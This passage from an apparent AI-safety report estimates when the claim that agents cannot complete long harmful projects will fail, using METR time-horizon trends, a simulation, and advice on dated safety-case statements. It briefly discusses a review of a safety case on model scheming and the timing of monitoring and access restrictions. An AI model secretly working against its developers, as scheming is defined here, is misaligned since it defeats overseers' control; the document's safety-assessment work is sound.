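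Changes to the task suite are the hardest source of error to isolate. The 2025 forecasts started from measurements on METR's original suite, while the 40 hours comes from its third version, where most human times are estimates. If the new times were too long by a factor of 2.3, the size of systematic error that ErnestScribbler tested, the 40 hours would really be 17, and Cotra's January forecast would be almost exactly right. But that would also mean agents had made no progress since Mythos Preview in April, which is hard to believe.

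A comparison in April, before the November suite, gives much the same errors. Against the 17.4 hours for Mythos Preview, the forecast by Kwa and colleagues was too low by 2.2 doublings, Greenblatt's by 1.5 and Cotra's by 1.1. The November suite therefore didn't create the errors, but the January change could have contributed to those in the forecasts by Kwa and colleagues and by Greenblatt.

The January change moved people's forecasts. A working month was about five doublings beyond Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, so the 34-day drop in METR's estimated doubling time alone brought the projected date for reaching it forward by almost six months, with no change in the models. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the switch to the new suite among the reasons its authors now expect automated coding sooner. One of them, Daniel, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.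 Anyone comparing two expiry dates should check that both come from the same suite before concluding that AI progress has sped up.

### Test results and real-world effects

A forecast can be right about test results and wrong about what agents do outside the test. When the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027 in February 2026, the 80% horizon was on pace with the corrected trajectory, but AI's effect on research was behind the forecast. The project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, so its figure for the end of that year was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. One reason for caution was METR's trial with experienced open-source developers, who took longer when they were allowed to use AI, even though agents already had horizons of about an hour.

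By November the comparison had reversed. The 80% horizon was far behind the corrected trajectory, but research at Anthropic had sped up at least as much as AI 2027 had predicted. AI 2027 predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR estimated a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which Mowshowitz places several months ahead of the scenario. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

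METR's estimate is uncertain and covers one company. If it is roughly right, though, AI 2027 was wrong about how long a task agents must be able to complete before they speed up research. This error matters more for the short-episode argument than an error in the trend. An evaluator who had projected horizons perfectly, but had taken the critical task length from AI 2027, would have expected the speed-up about a year too late.

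Forecasts of practical tasks were also uneven. In January, Cotra made ten predictions about what AI could do by the end of the year, and scored them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Overall, agents were reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than predicted. Mathematics was well ahead of the forecast, with several systems earning perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but organizing events was only roughly on track. Cotra could find no clear case of an agent planning a child's birthday party from start to finish, and thought a 100-guest wedding was still far off.

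METR had cited the same kind of failure in November 2025, and between then and August, agents' time horizons on its tasks grew about ninefold. Cotra suspected that an agent could manage the party if somebody spent enough on the setup, so the lack of examples may partly reflect low demand. The wedding is better evidence because it has an obvious market.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar result after testing six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organization. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

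Forecasters increasingly give separate figures for different kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, agents will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days on the same tasks. Despite predicting such a long 50% horizon on one kind of task, the author put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%.

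## Combining the estimates into an expiry date

An evaluator can combine the current horizon, the doubling time and the corrections for success rate, messy work and unreleased models into one expiry date. Each correction multiplies or divides a task length, so the evaluator can convert it into a number of doublings, add up the doublings, and multiply the total by the doubling time.

### One case from start to finish

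Our example is the claim that no agent can complete, unaided, a harmful software project that would take a person 160 hours. We assume that the project can't be split, that an agent could make about ten attempts before anyone stopped it, and that "no agent" includes unreleased models. The 50% horizon is 40 hours at the start of November 2026, and it doubles every 3.6 months.

The project is four times as long as the current horizon. The horizon needs two doublings to reach that length, which take 7.2 months, so without any corrections the claim fails in June 2027.

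Messy work postpones the expiry date. The work that OpenAI's researchers delegate suggested a 14-fold gap, but a factor of at least five of that gap may only reflect how well those researchers know their own code. Dividing 14 by five leaves a factor of 2.8, which adds about 1.5 doublings.

Repeated attempts bring the date forward. If ten attempts are worth about three independent ones, at least one will succeed half the time if each of the three has a 21% chance. This reduces the number of doublings needed by 1.2 under a constant failure rate and by 2.2 under the logistic curve, for a midpoint of 1.7. Unreleased models were 1 to 1.4 doublings ahead of released ones in March, which reduces the number by about another 1.2.

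| Step | Change in doublings | Doublings left | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean work, one attempt, released models | | 2.0 | June 2027 |
| Messy work | +1.5 | 3.5 | November 2027 |
| Ten attempts | −1.7 | 1.8 | May 2027 |
| Unreleased models | −1.2 | 0.6 | January 2027 |

The three corrections add up to 4.4 doublings, or about 16 months, if we ignore their direction. They mostly cancel, so together they move the date forward by only five months. An evaluator who applied only the correction for messy work would get November 2027, while one who applied only the other two would conclude that the claim had already failed in July 2026. Applying no corrections gives a better answer here than either of these partial corrections.

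Equivalently, the claim fails when the best released model has a 50% horizon of about 61 hours on clean tasks. This is a more useful number to watch than 160 hours because METR measures that horizon.

Which corrections apply depends on the claim. A developer assessing its own strongest model starts from that model's measured horizon and omits the last step. If defenders would stop the agent after one failure, the correction for repeated attempts does not apply, and the claim holds until July 2027, with unreleased models included.

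### Replacing single values with ranges

January 2027 is less exact than it looks, because every number behind it is uncertain. A simulation shows how the uncertainties combine. For each input, it uses a central value and a factor. Dividing and multiplying the central value by that factor gives a range with an 80% chance of containing the true value.

| Input | Central value | Factor either way | 80% range |
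|---|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon, $h_0$ | 40 hours | 2.3 | 17–92 hours |
| Doubling time, $D$ | 3.6 months | 1.5 | 2.4–5.4 months |
| Critical task length, $L$ | 160 hours | 4 | 40–640 hours |
| Messiness factor, $g$ | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1–8 |
| Success-rate factor, $a$ | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1–10 |
| Lead of unreleased models, $u$ | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.4–3.9 |

The ranges are judgments, though most have some basis in data. The factor for the starting horizon is the systematic error that ErnestScribbler tested. The factor of four for the critical task length is the margin that covered about 80% of METR's advance estimates, and there is no reason to expect estimates to be more accurate for a harmful project that nobody has carried out.

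The range for the doubling time is somewhat wider than the interval from Kinniment and colleagues, but it still gives only a 2% chance that it is above seven months. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. If that is right, the upper end of the range should be higher.

A messiness factor of 1 means agents do as well on the harmful project as on METR's tasks. A success-rate factor of 1 means extra attempts don't help, perhaps because the agent fails the same way each time. Ten independent attempts would give a success-rate factor of about 10 on the Weibull curve.

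Such ranges are safer if they are wider than feels natural, because agents reached the 80th percentile of Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 about two months early.

The simulation has four steps, and a spreadsheet can do them.

1. For each input, draw a random number $z$ from a standard normal distribution. If the central value is $c$ and the factor either way is $f$, the value for this run is

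$$x = c \times f^{\,z/1.28}$$

2. Put the six values into the formula for the wait in months:

$$m = D \log_2\left(\frac{L \times g}{h_0 \times a \times u}\right)$$

3. Add the wait to November 1, 2026. If it is negative, the claim had already failed by then.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and sort the dates.

The 1.28 is there because a standard normal number falls between −1.28 and 1.28 about 80% of the time. One run might draw a starting horizon of 30 hours, a critical task length of 250 hours, a messiness factor of 4, a factor of 2 each for repeated attempts and unreleased models, and a doubling time of four months. The ratio in the brackets is then 1,000 to 120, or 3.06 doublings. At four months per doubling, the wait is 12.2 months, which gives a date in November 2027.

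The next table gives the results for the 160-hour claim and the same claim about a 2,000-hour project (one working year).

| Result | 160 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the claim had failed by November 1, 2026 | 41% | 5% |
| 10th percentile | Already past | February 2027 |
| Median | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| 90th percentile | January 2028 | May 2029 |

METR's November 2025 projection varied only the starting horizon and the growth rate, so it left out most of the uncertainty in this table. METR wrote that it wanted to consider a wider range of uncertainties in future.

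These ranges may be slightly too wide, because the simulation treats the inputs as independent although some are linked. For example, if METR's 40 hours is double the true value, the messiness gap derived from it is also doubled, and the two errors cancel. Even if errors in the starting horizon canceled completely, the spread in the number of doublings left would shrink by only about 7%.

Errors in the starting horizon and the doubling time can also be linked. Anyone with METR's data can allow for this by taking both values from the same resample, as METR did.

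### Three cases by hand

A reader without a spreadsheet can get a similar picture from three cases, where "optimistic" means that the argument lasts longer. All six inputs falling at the favorable ends of their ranges at once would be a one-in-a-million coincidence, so the optimistic and pessimistic cases move each input only halfway to the end of its range, measured in doublings.

| | Optimistic | Central | Pessimistic |
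|---|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 26 hours | 40 hours | 61 hours |
| Critical task length | 320 hours | 160 hours | 80 hours |
| Doublings between them | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Messy work | +2.25 | +1.5 | +0.75 |
| Repeated attempts | −0.85 | −1.7 | −2.55 |
| Unreleased models | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| Doublings left | 4.2 | 0.6 | −3.0 |
| Doubling time | 4.4 months | 3.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Expiry date | May 2028 | January 2027 | February 2026 |

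In the pessimistic case, unreleased agents could have completed the project nine months before the starting date. That is conceivable for an 80-hour project with ten attempts, but nobody could have observed it.

### Which input moves the date most

We can rank the inputs by moving one at a time from one end of its range to the other while keeping the rest at their central values.

| Input | Shift for 160 hours | Shift for 2,000 hours |
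|---|---|---|
| Critical task length | 14 months | 14 months |
| Success-rate factor | 12 months | 12 months |
| Messiness factor | 11 months | 11 months |
| Starting horizon | 9 months | 9 months |
| Lead of unreleased models | 6 months | 6 months |
| Doubling time | 2 months | 13 months |

The critical task length has the largest effect on the expiry date in both columns. The doubling time, which people argue about most, hardly matters for the 160-hour claim because only 0.6 doublings remain. For the working-year claim, it has the second-largest effect.

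A developer could improve the first three inputs in the table on its own. It could have specialists independently estimate how long the harmful project would take, run agents many times on a harmless substitute to see whether they fail the same way each time, and measure how long newcomers take on messy tasks from its own work.

Improving any one estimate would not settle the date. Even if the developer knew the exact critical task length, the spread in the number of doublings left would shrink by only a fifth, because the other inputs would still vary.

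### Choosing a date to act

A safety decision should use a date earlier than the median, because a developer that has other safeguards ready on the median date has a 50% chance of being late. Being late is usually much worse than being early. Early safeguards cost money and inconvenience users, but late ones mean the developer has been relying on a false claim about a catastrophe.

A simple rule gives the percentile to use. Suppose that each month without safeguards after the claim has failed costs *k* times as much as each month of having them before they are needed. The expected cost is lowest if the safeguards are ready on the date by which the claim has failed with probability

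$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

If retiring the argument a month late is nine times as bad as retiring it a month early, the developer should set the expiry date at the 10th percentile of the estimated failure date. METR's 2.5% cutoff for its worst case corresponds to a ratio of 39 to 1. By that standard, even the claim about a working year is no longer usable, because there was a 5% chance that it had failed by November.

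Very early percentiles are less reliable, though, because they depend on the extreme ends of the input ranges, where there is the least evidence. The difference between a 2% and a 5% chance in this simulation comes mostly from how wide somebody chose to make the ranges, so a developer shouldn't let a decision depend on it.

The developer also has to subtract the time needed to put the other safeguards in place. Suppose better monitoring and security would take six months. For the working-year claim, the 10th percentile is February 2027, so the work should have started in August 2026. A developer that used the median would start 11 months later, in July 2027.

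The lead time should include the time it takes to notice that agents have improved, which can be months for a developer that waits for public results. If the date for acting has already passed, as it has here, the developer should start on the safeguards now and, until they are ready, restrict what the agents can reach.

### What published guidance requires

Guidance on safety cases generally calls for keeping them up to date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case in established industries as a document that developers maintain from the start of a system's development until its retirement. This implies regular revision but doesn't specify how long a particular argument remains valid.

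*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is more specific. Google DeepMind had argued that its models lacked the abilities needed for scheming, which means secretly working against their developers. The review recommends that outside reviewers find out how long a safety case is supposed to remain valid and ask for a justification of that period. It also recommends that the case itself explain what observed behavior would invalidate it.

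According to the review, some of the abilities that scheming requires, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, also make the model a better product. The developer is then working to create abilities whose absence its safety case relies on. Companies train agents to do longer tasks for the same commercial reason, so we should not expect the short-episode argument to last by default.

The most detailed proposal, in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), borrows from DO-330, a standard for the software tools that engineers use to build and check aircraft software. Under DO-330, a tool's approval lapses when certain changes occur, and the applicant has to show that it still holds. The paper proposes that AI governance documents work the same way. Each would state which events end its validity, how long it lasts if none of them happens, and who has to start the new assessment.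 The paper found no existing AI governance document that does all this.

Company policies contain parts of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google's commitment to update its framework at least once a year, or sooner if the company has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. Google may also choose to test its models more often if fast progress erodes its safety buffer, and to revise its safety cases after monitoring models in use, but the framework requires neither. The evaluation supports the provision for revising safety cases but recommends more detail about what would make a revision necessary.

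A yearly review is too slow for an argument about task length. If the review interval is *r* months, the horizon grows between reviews by a factor of

$$2^{r/D}$$

At 3.6 months per doubling, the required margin is a factor of 10 for a yearly review, 3.2 for a review every six months, and 1.8 for one every three months. The 160-hour claim had a central margin of a factor of 1.5 in November, which would last less than three months. METR's practice of stating a six-month outlook and naming the exceptions comes closest to the aviation paper's recommendation, although six months is a long time at the present pace.

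### Writing a dated statement

A sound statement starts with the claim, specified by the harm, the agents covered, and whether people may be helping them. It then gives the critical task length in human time and the relevant success rate, including how many attempts the agent gets.

The same model can have different horizons under different test conditions, so besides citing its data, the statement should give the task suite, the measurement date, how the evaluators scored cheating, and how much computing the agent could use. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then, and found only a modest benefit beyond five million. Newer agents may gain more from large budgets, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

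METR's evaluation also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified. OpenAI said, for example, that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and that it had shared any techniques known to improve performance dramatically. A statement should list such assurances because it should lapse if any of them proves false.

After the data, the statement gives the range of dates, the chance that the claim has already failed, the next review date, and the name of whoever is responsible for the review. It ends with a list of observations that would require withdrawing it at once. Somebody has to be able to make those observations, which isn't guaranteed. In 2025, METR estimated the longest horizon its suite could measure by combining the best result that any agent had achieved on each task. This hypothetical agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes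 when seven problematic tasks were excluded. If OpenAI's agents had reached 20 hours, the level METR's conclusion relied on, METR probably could not have measured it with that suite.

The simulation can provide a numerical trigger. For the working-year claim, the chance of failure reaches 10% when the best released model has a measured 50% horizon of about 75 hours. General progress can also be a trigger. According to Cotra, Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress also applies if the company only expects the doubling. This is sensible because the company doesn't have to wait for it to show up in its results.

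Here is an invented example of a badly made statement:

> Today's agents can only work on their own for a few hours, so they cannot carry out a large harmful project. We expect this to remain true until 2028.

"A few hours" could be run time or human time, and "large" could mean a week or several years. The statement gives no success rate and no data. It turns a median into a promise, since 2028 is roughly when the claim about a working year has an even chance of having failed. It also leaves no time to prepare anything else, and no observation would oblige the company to withdraw it. A corrected version, for a project that really would take a working year, might look like this:

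> As of December 5, 2026, we think it unlikely that any agent, released or not, can complete the software project in our threat assessment without human help. The project's longest indivisible part would take a skilled newcomer about 2,000 hours (80% range 500 to 8,000). We allow for ten attempts and treat this as requiring a 21% success rate on each. We start from a 50% horizon of 40 hours, reported from METR's November 2026 results, and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Most human times in METR's task suite are estimates. We think there is about a 1 in 15 chance that our claim has already failed. Our 80% range for its expiry is February 2027 to May 2029, with a median of January 2028. Replacement safeguards will take six months, so we have started work on them and have restricted our agents' access in the meantime. The head of safety will review this statement by January 15, 2027. We will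 withdraw it at once if a released model has a measured 50% horizon of 75 hours or more, if any agent completes our harmless substitute for the project, if somebody shows how to divide the project into much shorter pieces, if we observe or expect AI doubling the pace of AI progress, or if an assurance behind the measurements proves false.
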